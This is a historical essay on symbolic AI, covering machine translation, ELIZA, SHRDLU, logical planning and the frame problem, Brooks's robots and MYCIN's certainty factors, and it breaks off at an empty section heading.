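Work on hand-written translation programs continued on a smaller scale. In 1970 the US Air Force replaced its earlier system with SYSTRAN, whose large dictionaries and rules produced rough translations that specialists could use. The big improvement in quality came from programs trained on existing translations. From the late 1980s researchers at IBM fitted statistical models to sentences that people had already translated, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Neural networks replaced these models in the main public services from about 2016.

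A trained model learns to give high probability to the translations that people actually wrote, without any entry stating that playpens are larger than toy boxes. Because the right translation of "pen" depends on the words around it, such as "toy" and "Little John", the model learns to use them. This partly vindicates the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum launched much of the field. Weaver had suggested that enough neighbouring words would fix the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, because it worked only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. Besides the neighbouring words, a trained model uses whatever it has learned from an enormous number of other sentences.

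Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no computer could have it. His argument, like Dreyfus's, holds up much better against hand-written rules than against machines that learn, and he partly saw this himself. In 1960 he doubted that machines unable to "learn, in a sophisticated sense of this word," would ever consistently produce high-quality translations, though two years later he called speculation about using learning machines for translation "premature". Even his 1953 estimate looks reasonable. A model with 100 billion learned parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 trillion bits.

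One of his warnings applies more to trained models than to the programs he knew. He objected to systems that would always print a single smooth translation and be right about 95 per cent of the time, because readers could not tell where the errors were. He called such output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". Trained models also make errors that their fluent text hides, which is why people still check translations of contracts and medical instructions. However, he compared machines with the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and machines are probably no longer far below that standard for ordinary prose in widely used languages.

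His doubt seems to have begun with logic and grown with experience. He had expressed it before any large project had time to fail. He moved from "not soon" to "not at all" after spending the autumn of 1958 visiting almost every major American group and finding that they had solved many problems, but mainly the easy ones.

### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that carried on a typed conversation without any knowledge of its subject. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described how it searched each message for a keyword, compared the message with templates attached to that keyword, and put part of it into a stock phrase. His own example shows the steps:

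| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The user types a message | You are very helpful |
| The program replaces "you" with "I" | I are very helpful |
| It tries the template "… I remind you of …" | No match |
| It tries the template "… I are …" | Match, with "very helpful" left over |
| It adds the leftover words to a stock phrase | What makes you think I am very helpful |

The next time that template matched, the program used the next stock phrase on its list, so that the replies varied. Keywords also had ranks. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and "everybody" ranked higher because it often refers to somebody in particular, so ELIZA could print a question about who that was. If a message contained no keyword, the program printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

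ELIZA could look perceptive when it returned to earlier remarks. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user says early on, "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program did this without connecting the two ideas. It had stored a reworded copy of an earlier sentence containing "my", and it printed the copy because "Bullies" matched none of its keywords.

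Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The user supplies the knowledge and the purpose, so the program needs very little of its own. The largest dictionary anyone had tried contained about fifty keywords.

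Weizenbaum published the details of ELIZA partly to spoil its effect, because he expected readers who saw how it worked to think they could have written it. He held that the test of understanding is whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not just keep a conversation going. For example, someone who says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife may be widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA could not work this out because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Adding keywords would not help, since the limit lay in the program itself, not in its list of rules. In 1966 Weizenbaum still hoped for a better version with a store of facts about the world, which would reveal what it had failed to understand instead of hiding it.

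### Weizenbaum's claims of 1976

People's reactions to ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum more than its limits did. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some observers believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Willison (2026) quotes his 1976 comment that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

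Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, made a claim about understanding and a claim about morals. It was plain from ELIZA's design that the program understood nothing. Weizenbaum was more careful about future machines than his critics supposed. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had seen no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach in principle. But he thought a computer would acquire its knowledge through experiences very different from a human upbringing, so its intelligence would always be "alien" to certain human concerns, however powerful its reasoning.

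The moral claim was that people ought not to hand some tasks to machines even if the machines can do them. Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* took this to be the subject of the whole book. Psychotherapy was the main case in Weizenbaum's dispute with McCarthy, who could not see the objection if the machine cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do great harm to the culture.

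Whether a machine can understand a patient is a separate question from whether it should treat one. A machine could understand a patient well and still be the wrong choice as a therapist, while a program that understands nothing can be harmless if it only books appointments. McCarthy's objection is strongest when the patient would otherwise get no treatment. Weizenbaum's reply rests partly on a prediction about how patients will come to see themselves. Researchers could test that, but his prediction about the wider culture would be much harder to check.

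Today's language models largely pass the test Weizenbaum set in 1966. They take the earlier conversation into account and can work out what may follow when an unmarried man mentions his wife, even though nobody wrote a script for that case. ELIZA is poor evidence about whether people could write an AGI by hand, because Weizenbaum never tried to give it knowledge or reasoning. His doubts came from watching its users, and his conclusions in 1976 were mostly ethical.

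Better performance does not answer the moral claim, and it probably makes the question more pressing. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* cites OpenAI's head of safety, who posted that she had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT's voice mode. Weizenbaum hoped to prevent such reactions by explaining how the program worked. Explanation is less effective now, because even a full account of how engineers train a language model does not let anyone say "I could have written that".

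### SHRDLU and the table of blocks

As a doctoral student at MIT between 1968 and 1970, Winograd built SHRDLU, a program that did have knowledge and reasoned about it. It operated a simulated robot arm over a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. It kept a list of facts about these objects, such as each one's colour, size and position, and what it rested on. The user typed commands and questions in English.

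The first command in Winograd's published dialogue was "Pick up a big red block". The program dealt with it roughly as follows:

1. The parser, the part that works out grammatical structure, identified a command with the verb "pick up" and the object "a big red block".
2. The program turned the object phrase into a small search procedure, to find something that is a block, is red and is big. Because the phrase began with "a", any such block would do.
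3. It ran the search on its list of facts and found one. The list also showed that a green block was sitting on top of it.
4. The planner looked up how to pick something up. The top of the object had to be clear, so clearing it became a subgoal.
5. To clear it, the planner had to find an empty space for the green block and move it there.
6. The arm then picked up the red block, and the program updated its facts.

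Like the General Problem Solver, SHRDLU worked backwards from a goal through the conditions for reaching it. It also kept a record of its goals, so when asked why it had moved a block, it could name the goal the move served. If the user told it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant.

SHRDLU used its facts to understand sentences as well as to act on them. Grammatically, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that a pyramid now on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto a block already in the box. SHRDLU could check whether there was a blue pyramid on a block and, if there was none, reject the first reading. Bar-Hillel had said that translation programs could not use knowledge of the world to settle this kind of ambiguity, but a hand-coded system could do so for the objects on Winograd's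 table.

### Why the method stayed on the table

SHRDLU could rely on its facts because Winograd had made the world they described. Its database contained every object and every property that mattered, so if it had no record of a blue pyramid on a block, there was no such pyramid. In a database about an ordinary kitchen, a fact is usually missing only because nobody wrote it down. A program that treats missing facts as false will reject correct readings of sentences without indicating any uncertainty.

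Words also had fewer meanings in SHRDLU's world of blocks than they do elsewhere. "Pick up" had one meaning, which Winograd could define with a procedure for the simulated arm. People also pick up a telephone, a language, a bill, a signal and a child from school. Adding a procedure for each meaning is not enough, because the program must then choose among them using further facts about bills and schools.

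The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that might affect one another. With 50,000, there are about 1.25 billion. Most pairs never matter, so the number of pairs is not an estimate of the number of rules needed. But a programmer still has to know which pairs matter, and it is possible to check them all in a world as small as SHRDLU's tabletop.

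Many researchers at MIT hoped to start with such "micro-worlds" and later enlarge them or join them together. This was reasonable, since physicists also begin with simplified cases, and a physicist who ignores friction can add it later as another term in the equations. But Winograd had left out uncertainty, changing purposes and most of what words can mean, and nobody knew how to add these without redesigning the whole program.

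Even within its world, SHRDLU was less capable than the dialogue suggests. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the famous conversation line by line, and that the program had only some chance of answering a question that wasn't in it. He said he had needed a demonstration, and nobody had pressed him to make a program other people could use.

Current language models can handle the range of subjects that SHRDLU could not. They can handle all the uses of "pick up" because the text they were trained on included those uses. However, SHRDLU based each move of its arm on a complete record of where everything was, while a language model that only writes out a plan may lose track of a block. Engineers can reduce this risk by connecting the model to a conventional program that checks each move.

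### Winograd's case against his own method

After SHRDLU, Winograd worked with colleagues at Xerox on a general computer language for representing knowledge, but it did not lead to the broad understanding they had hoped for. He also discussed the subject with Dreyfus and other philosophers. In a remark quoted on the quotation site Quotewise, he said that communicating with a computer in ordinary language depends on real intelligence in the listener. Because computers lacked that intelligence, he thought other ways of communicating with them could work better.

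In 1986 Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person says yes. The first person looks and cannot find any, and the second explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer might try to repair it by defining "water" as a drinkable quantity of liquid. That definition fails if the person asking is worried that damp will spoil something stored there, because then a few drops on a shelf would count. The question's meaning depends on purposes and habits that the speakers share but do not normally state. Winograd and Flores argued that when programmers fix a set of objects and properties in advance, they also fix what the program will be unable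 to take into account. This problem never arose in SHRDLU because only one person had decided what mattered on the table.

They also rejected the idea that thinking consists of manipulating mental representations of a world that exists independently of the observer. *A More General Critique of AI*, a Swarthmore College web page, gives the example of a stick lit with white light from one side and red light from the other. One of its shadows looks green, although no green light is present, so the colour cannot simply be a copy of something outside the observer. The example shows that perception involves the perceiver, but it does little to show that machines cannot understand, because a computer can also process colours relative to their surroundings.

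Winograd and Flores drew on the philosophy of speech to argue that saying something means taking on a commitment. Someone who promises to be at a meeting, for example, owes an explanation if they don't turn up. A computer can print the same promise, but Winograd and Flores thought that only people could be bound by it. They therefore wanted designers to stop trying to build substitutes for people and instead build tools that help people keep track of their commitments to one another.

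Winograd re-examined AI's methods in a 1991 essay, *Thinking machines: Can there be? Are we?* He blamed the field's troubles on "patchwork rationalism" rather than on silicon or Boolean logic. By this he meant building a mind by writing explicit rules for separate pieces of reasoning and joining them together. In a line from the essay included in *Terry Winograd*, a collection of his quotations, he compares AI's techniques to bureaucracy. An office that follows written rules is consistent and can employ people with little judgement, but it copes badly with cases the rules don't cover. Adding rules lets it handle more cases but does not improve its clerks' judgement.

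This is a strong argument against hand-coding, and Winograd had tried hand-coding himself. It also improves on Bar-Hillel's argument by leaving open whether other kinds of machine could succeed. In the same essay, Winograd likened AI researchers to alchemists, but added that physicists had eventually turned lead into gold with a particle accelerator, so the visionaries of AI might turn out to be right in the same way. Trained language models fit the comparison to the extent that they got their results by a different method and at great expense.

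Language models also handle the refrigerator example, at least as a challenge to performance. If a thirsty person asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, a model will normally interpret the question as being about something to drink, and it will interpret it differently if the conversation has been about damp. No programmer had to list the purposes for which people ask about water. The argument about commitment is separate because it concerns who is responsible for a statement, not how well a machine can produce one. A company can accept responsibility for what its program tells customers, but then the commitment belongs to the company.

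## Logical planners and Brooks's robots

SHRDLU reasoned from a complete list of facts about a tabletop that Winograd had invented. McCarthy wanted a program that could reason about the ordinary world. People would write common-sense knowledge as axioms in mathematical logic, and the program would deduce from them what to do. When he presented an early version of the idea in 1958, Bar-Hillel commented that it involved some philosophical presuppositions. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) was partly an answer to him.

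### A program that proves its plans

McCarthy and Hayes split intelligence into two parts. The "epistemological" part is to represent the world so that solutions follow from the stored facts. The "heuristic" part, which they left aside, is to find those solutions. Their proposed reasoning program would hold its beliefs, its goals and descriptions of its own subroutines as sentences of logic. It would look for a course of action it could prove would reach the goal, then carry it out.

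One of their examples was a telephone call. In simplified form, the axioms were:

- If the caller has a phone book that lists someone, then after looking up the entry the caller knows that person's number.
- If the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home, then after the caller dials the number the two are in conversation.

Suppose the caller has a phone book and a telephone, and the other person is listed and at home. Looking up the number and dialling it will obviously work, but that conclusion does not follow from the axioms. None of them rules out that opening the phone book makes the caller lose the telephone or the other person leave home.

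McCarthy and Hayes knew that one could try to get an intelligent program without solving such problems, by letting programs mutate and compete in a demanding simulated environment. They thought this might succeed but considered it dangerous, because a program its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They expected that trying to understand intelligence would succeed sooner. That expectation is the opposite of the training-first claim, although simulated evolution is not the procedure that later produced the strongest trained models. They also conceded that ordinary language cannot express what people know about recognizing a particular face. Dreyfus had said something similar about skill.

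### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding a statement that people still have their telephones after looking up a number. For a program with n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might have to write mn such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about facts that the action doesn't change. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact.

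The axioms about what does change cause trouble too. Dialling a listed number may fail because someone has inked out the entry, the phone company misprinted it, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. Whoever writes the axiom can add each exception as a condition, but can always think of another. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem. He and Hayes suggested rules that hold "normally", but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

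Ordinary logic cannot accommodate such rules, because in it a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Around 1980 several researchers devised nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can do so. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the axioms allow. He hoped a single axiom would then replace the 100,000: a fact stays true after an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

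### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tested whether these logics gave the expected answers. The story in Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, needs only four axioms:

1. A certain person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, a shooting event is abnormal with respect to the person's staying alive, and the person is dead afterwards.
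4. A fact that is true before an event is true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots at another person. People reason through this story in the order it happens. Nothing suggests that loading a gun kills anyone, so the other person is still alive afterwards, and by axiom 2 the gun is loaded. Nothing suggests that waiting changes anything, so the other person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By axiom 3, the shot then kills the other person.

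The axioms also allow someone to reason backwards. If the shot was not abnormal with respect to staying alive, then by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded at the time of the shot. But by axiom 2 it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's staying loaded. In this version, the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait, and the person survives.

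| | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormal event | the shot | the wait |

Circumscription rejects a story only if another story has some but not all of its abnormalities and no others. These two stories each have one abnormal event, but the events are different, so circumscription rejects neither. A program may conclude only what is true in both stories, which is that the person is either alive or dead after the shot.

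Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, one by Raymond Reiter and one that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle. Their paper won a prize, and they published a revised version as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The example is damaging because it is so small. Hanks and McDermott had written only four axioms, and they were still wrong about what followed from them. Waiting does not appear in any of the axioms. Human readers know that guns do not unload themselves, and can easily assume that the axioms contain this knowledge.

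### What the later solutions solved

Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham's was to prefer the story in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, which selects the intended one. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that its user could state such a preference. Hanks and McDermott replied that the right answer now came entirely from the preference, and that someone had to decide separately for each kind of problem which conclusions were sensible and then find an axiom that produced them. They also pointed out that "as late as possible" would be wrong if several years passed between the wait and the shot. Shoham's preference also gives odd explanations, such as that a car missing from a car park after two nights was stolen on the second.

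In 1989 Baker and Ginsberg wrote in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* that the problem had provoked such a flurry of responses that it was hard to imagine what another could add. They still proposed their own, based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose.

Reiter published a simpler answer in 1991, using ordinary logic. Instead of one axiom for each pair of an action and an unaffected fact, the programmer writes one axiom for each fact, listing everything that can make it true or false. For the gun and the person, where a is any action:

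loaded after a ⟺ a is "load", or (loaded before a, and a is not "unload")

alive after a ⟺ alive before a, and not (a is "shoot" and the gun was loaded)

Waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded. The shot then makes the second line false, and the person is dead. A thousand facts now need about a thousand of these axioms instead of 100,000. Murray Shanahan's *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) got a similar result with a logic of events. The program first settles which events occurred and what effects they have, then works out what is true, so it can't avoid the death by supposing that the gun was unloaded. Shanahan's method also covers simultaneous actions and continuous change, such as a sink filling with water.

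These methods solve the problem that McCarthy and Hayes stated if the programmer has listed every way each fact can change. Reiter included the qualifier "sometimes" in his paper's title. The condition is reasonable for a warehouse or a spacecraft, but in an ordinary house a child might take the bullets out of the gun, and the programmer may not have written an axiom to cover that.

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates this technical problem from a philosophical one with the same name. The philosophical problem is how a reasoner knows which of its beliefs an event might affect without going through them all. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with an imaginary robot that must get its spare battery out of a room containing a bomb. The bomb explodes while the robot is deducing that pulling out the wagon carrying the battery will not change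 the colour of the walls. With Reiter's axioms the robot could prove this more briefly, but it could not tell from them that the walls don't matter. Dreyfus made the same point about the horse race, and a better notation for facts does not answer it.

### McDermott's case against his own field

McDermott had been criticizing the habits of AI researchers for a decade before the shooting problem. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked "wishful mnemonics", his term for labels that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. A programmer who names the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed proving. McDermott recommended calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed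 G1073, the program records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073. McDermott thought that the name "General Problem Solver" had also caused needless excitement, and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better.

The same test turns "A cup is a container", one of the kitchen facts from the start of this report, into "G12 is a G47". The program's knowledge of cups is then limited to what it can derive from its other statements about G12, which is usually very little. McDermott also complained that researchers described programs they had only partly built and seldom documented their failures. He wrote as an insider and ended by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

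McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, went further and gave up the attempt to formalize common sense in logic. The most ambitious version of that attempt was Hayes's "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978, which called for an all-out effort to write down everyday physical knowledge as axioms before writing programs to use it. Its supporters held the widely shared view that a program needs a great deal of knowledge, and concluded that people should write that knowledge down first. McDermott argued that this conclusion depended on the unstated premise that much of thinking is deduction. If it isn't, nobody can tell from a list of axioms what a program will be able to work out, or when the list is long enough.

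He thought that very few interesting inferences are deductions. For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup can infer that somebody probably drank the soda, but can't deduce it, because somebody may have poured it away. He considered six possible defences of the logical approach and rejected them all. One was that a second set of axioms could control how the program used the first. He replied that if such axioms could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

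McCarthy answered some of this in the unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the soda-cup inference involves more than deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it. He wrote that his group had solved the shooting problem in a few months, and that logic was "the only game in town". He bet that anyone who devised another notation for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. A draft in his files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), makes a stronger point. People who see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles may be using their eyes, but once mathematicians had worked out geometry, the same step could also be a deduction. The useful question is therefore which inferences a machine could make by deduction, however people make them. The draft admits that each such advance took many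 years of "painfully slow progress". Common sense has a great many aspects, so this reply supports the view that the project is possible but implies that it would take a very long time.

Other replies accepted much of McDermott's case but disagreed about what should follow. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, argued that reasoning is an activity, so a reasoner needs preferences and plans as well as beliefs to decide which conclusions are worth drawing. He thought researchers could still write all of these down before programming, and that McDermott was too pessimistic in giving that up. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not been critical enough. They argued that logic can check whether a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help find one. In their experience, much of what experts know is missing from textbooks and emerges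 only when an expert watches a "stupid" program go wrong. They recommended repeatedly building, testing and revising programs.

Carl Hewitt of MIT raised a difficulty that none of the six defences addresses. In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets a program prove anything, and large bodies of knowledge contain contradictions. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, described a nuclear power station that is provably safe according to one small theory and provably unsafe according to another. People settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation. He estimated that computers would need hundreds of thousands of these small theories to participate effectively in the work of organizations.

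Nearly all the alternatives still required people to write the knowledge. Doyle proposed that they write preferences too, Bobrow and Stefik that they write the knowledge in rounds, and Hewitt that the pieces be allowed to conflict. The dispute over logic therefore did little to challenge the claim about labour, and Hewitt's estimate tends to support it. More than thirty years later, Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, looked back at the formal theories of time, physics and other minds that Hayes, Reiter and others had produced. They admired the work but noted that it had generally not led to complete systems pursuing goals in the world. They compared programs of this kind to calculators, because a person still has to choose the question and decide what to do with the answer. Today's language models can usually predict what happens to the person in the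 shooting story without axioms about persistence, though they do not prove it.

### How hard planning is

Planning programs had mostly avoided the frame problem by assuming that an action changed only the facts listed as its effects. The best known was STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 for a wheeled robot called Shakey. Each action in STRIPS came with a list of the facts it made true and a list of the facts it made false.

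In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987), David Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, worked out mathematically what planners of this type could do. Planning for several goals is difficult because the steps towards one can interfere with another. Someone who wants to paint a ladder and a ceiling, for example, should paint the ceiling first, because nobody can climb the ladder while its paint is wet. Chapman's planner, TWEAK, left the order of steps open until a conflict like this forced a decision. He proved that every plan it produced would work, and that it would eventually find a plan if one existed.

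He then proved that no planner could do much better in general. Any computation can be rewritten as a planning problem of this kind, if there is no limit on the number of possible facts. A method that could always determine whether a plan existed could therefore determine whether any program would ever stop, and Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can do that.

Chapman's other main result concerns actions whose effects depend on the circumstances, such as a shot that kills only if the gun is loaded. With such actions, even checking whether a fact is certain to hold at some point in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. TWEAK could check this quickly only because its actions were simpler, with effects that never varied. Tom Bylander later showed that planning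 remains extremely hard in the worst case even when the number of facts is finite and the actions are simple.

These results concern the worst case, and most problems people meet are easier. Later planners with good heuristics solved large practical problems. In May 1999 one of them, part of NASA's Remote Agent, planned the activities of the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. Its engineers had written down the relevant parts of the spacecraft and its goals, and nobody was there to interfere with it. Chapman's theorems rule out a single planner that is efficient on every problem, but people don't have such a planner either. The theorems are better evidence that an AGI would need to know which problems to plan for and which to handle in some other way.

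### Pengi

Chapman took his results as a reason to doubt planning itself. He joined Philip Agre, another MIT student, who had been making notes on everyday routines such as getting breakfast. Agre thought people mostly improvise, using plans like a friend's directions to help them decide what to do and relying on what they see along the way for the rest.

In 1987 the two described Pengi, a program that played the arcade game Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and can kick a block so that it slides and crushes a bee. A conventional planner would record the position of every block and bee and update the records as things moved. Pengi had no such model and made no plans. It picked out things by their relation to the player at that moment, such as "the bee chasing me" or "the block I could kick at it", and a network of simple logic gates turned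 these into the next move. A rule about "the bee chasing me" applied to whichever bee was doing so, so Pengi did not need to reason about each bee separately.

Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi played badly, although it could get behind a block, kick it at a bee, and run away. It had no camera and got its information about the game from the simulation's data. They had also designed its network by hand. Dreyfus, whose work had influenced them, objected in 2007 that Pengi followed a fixed rule for each kind of object, so the program involved no skill and learned nothing. His objection seems fair, because although Agre and Chapman had removed the plans and the model of the world from the program, a person still had to foresee each useful way of seeing the game. Chapman later warned, in the Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, that demonstrations of apparent AI capabilities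 are often misleading.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar argument about machines that had to move through real rooms. Shakey had used its camera to build a description of its surroundings, planned from that description, and then acted. Brooks thought this had worked only because Shakey's builders had simplified the rooms, using plain walls and large painted blocks. He instead proposed dividing a robot's control into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour by itself.

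His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

1. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things. The robot moved away from nearby objects and stopped if something was directly ahead.
2. The next layer made it wander, by choosing a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The top layer looked for distant open places and steered towards them, replacing the random direction with its own.

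Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and somebody steps in front of it. The lowest layer reacts to the sonar readings and turns the robot aside. The top layer detects from the wheels' movement that the robot is off course and corrects the heading. No part of the program represents a person or revises a plan. If the top layer fails, the robot still wanders without bumping into things.

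In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks argued that it was better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that keeps looking at its surroundings does not have to rely on a stored description that goes out of date. It also avoids much of the frame problem, because it can check whether a door is still open instead of inferring that nothing has closed it.

This works for what a robot can sense, but nobody can see from outside whether the closed gun in the shooting story is loaded. A robot that had watched someone load it would have to remember. In a 1991 reply, "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?", the philosopher David Kirsh raised the general objection that many human activities depend on concepts of things that are absent, past or only possible. Brooks's own group soon moved in this direction when his student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that stored landmarks and used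 them to find its way back to places. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, sold its first Roomba vacuum cleaners in 2002. They cleaned without a map, but in 2015 the company introduced one that made maps, which let it cover a whole storey more systematically.

Brooks also argued from evolution. It took far longer to get from the first single-celled life to insects than from the first large mammals to people with writing and expert knowledge, so he inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and survive. Models trained only on text are evidence against this, and against Dreyfus's claim about the body. Brooks has some defence, because people with bodies wrote that text, but engineers did not first have to build a machine that could move about and survive like an insect.

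People had written all of Allen's layers by hand. Each was a set of small machines that switched between a few states according to rules, and Brooks and his students adjusted the rules until the robot behaved properly. Brooks objected to symbolic models of the world, not to hand-coding, and he later disputed Sutton's bitter lesson. The layered method made simple behaviours easier to build, because nobody had to describe the room. But whoever added a layer had to work out how it would interact with the layers below, and nobody showed that this would stay manageable for a robot with thousands of behaviours.

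### Cog

In 1993 Brooks turned from insect-like robots to a humanlike one. He and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed Cog, which would have a head, a torso and arms, and be fixed to a stand at MIT. They meant it to see, hear and handle objects, and to learn to think by building on its bodily experience through stages of increasingly abstract tasks. They reasoned that human thought depends on having a human body and on growing up among people, so a robot with humanlike intelligence would need something like both.

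Over the next ten years, Brooks's students gave Cog skills such as following a moving object with its eyes, finding faces, turning a crank, sawing wood and playing with a Slinky. Cog learned some of its skills. To learn to point, it looked at a target, moved its arm, saw how far the arm was from where it was looking, and used the error to adjust the next attempt. In later experiments, it poked objects to find their boundaries, since parts that moved together belonged to the same object.

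These were real results in robotics, but Cog never became the mind that Brooks and Stein had proposed. It never learned to hold a conversation or reason about anything abstract, and the project wound down in the early 2000s. Individual students had written most of its skills as separate projects. In a 1999 account, Brooks and his colleagues listed coherence, or getting a robot with many simultaneous behaviours to act as a single agent, among the problems still to solve. Cog's learning was also narrow. Each learning procedure adjusted one skill that a person had chosen and set up, and nothing Cog learned about pointing helped it understand a sentence. Turing had hoped that a child machine would need little built-in mechanism, but Cog's builders spent a decade on that mechanism without reaching the stage at which ordinary teaching could take over.

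## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Years before Brooks planned Cog, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had decided to concentrate on one subject at a time. Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, argued that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge of a subject, not from a general search method like that of GPS. Expert systems put this idea into practice by giving advice in a narrow field, using rules that programmers obtained from people who work in it. Companies bought expert systems in large numbers in the 1980s, and their experience is some of the best evidence of how much work it takes to write knowledge by hand.

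### How MYCIN reasoned

Edward Shortliffe wrote MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s with Bruce Buchanan, who also reviewed Weizenbaum's book, and others. It advised doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to reason from incomplete evidence. Each of its several hundred rules had a certainty factor, a number that showed how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion. Three simplified rules in the same style are:

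- **Rule A:** If the organism grew only in the bottle without oxygen, it is anaerobic (0.8).
- **Rule B:** If the organism is rod-shaped, anaerobic and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- **Rule C:** If the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body and probably entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (0.7).

The program works backwards from the question it has to answer:

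1. It looks for rules that identify an organism and tries rule B.
2. It asks about the stain and the shape. The doctor answers "Gram-negative" and "rod", and is sure of both.
3. Rule B also requires an anaerobic organism. Rule A can establish that, so the program asks where the organism grew. The doctor's answer satisfies rule A, which gives "anaerobic" a certainty of 0.8.
4. The program treats a set of conditions as only as certain as the weakest one. Rule B therefore supports *Bacteroides* with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
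5. The doctor's other answers fully satisfy rule C, which adds support of 0.7. The program applies this to the doubt that remains: 0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.844.

The opening instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, also let doctors who are unsure of an answer give it a lower certainty. If the doctor gave "rod" a certainty of only 0.5, rule B would contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total would fall to 0.79.

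Experts estimated these numbers, which are not probabilities. The formula in step 5 treats each rule as separate evidence, so it counts a clue twice if two rules depend on it. But the rules were easy to inspect. A doctor could ask MYCIN to justify its advice, and it would show the rules it had used.

### The blinded test

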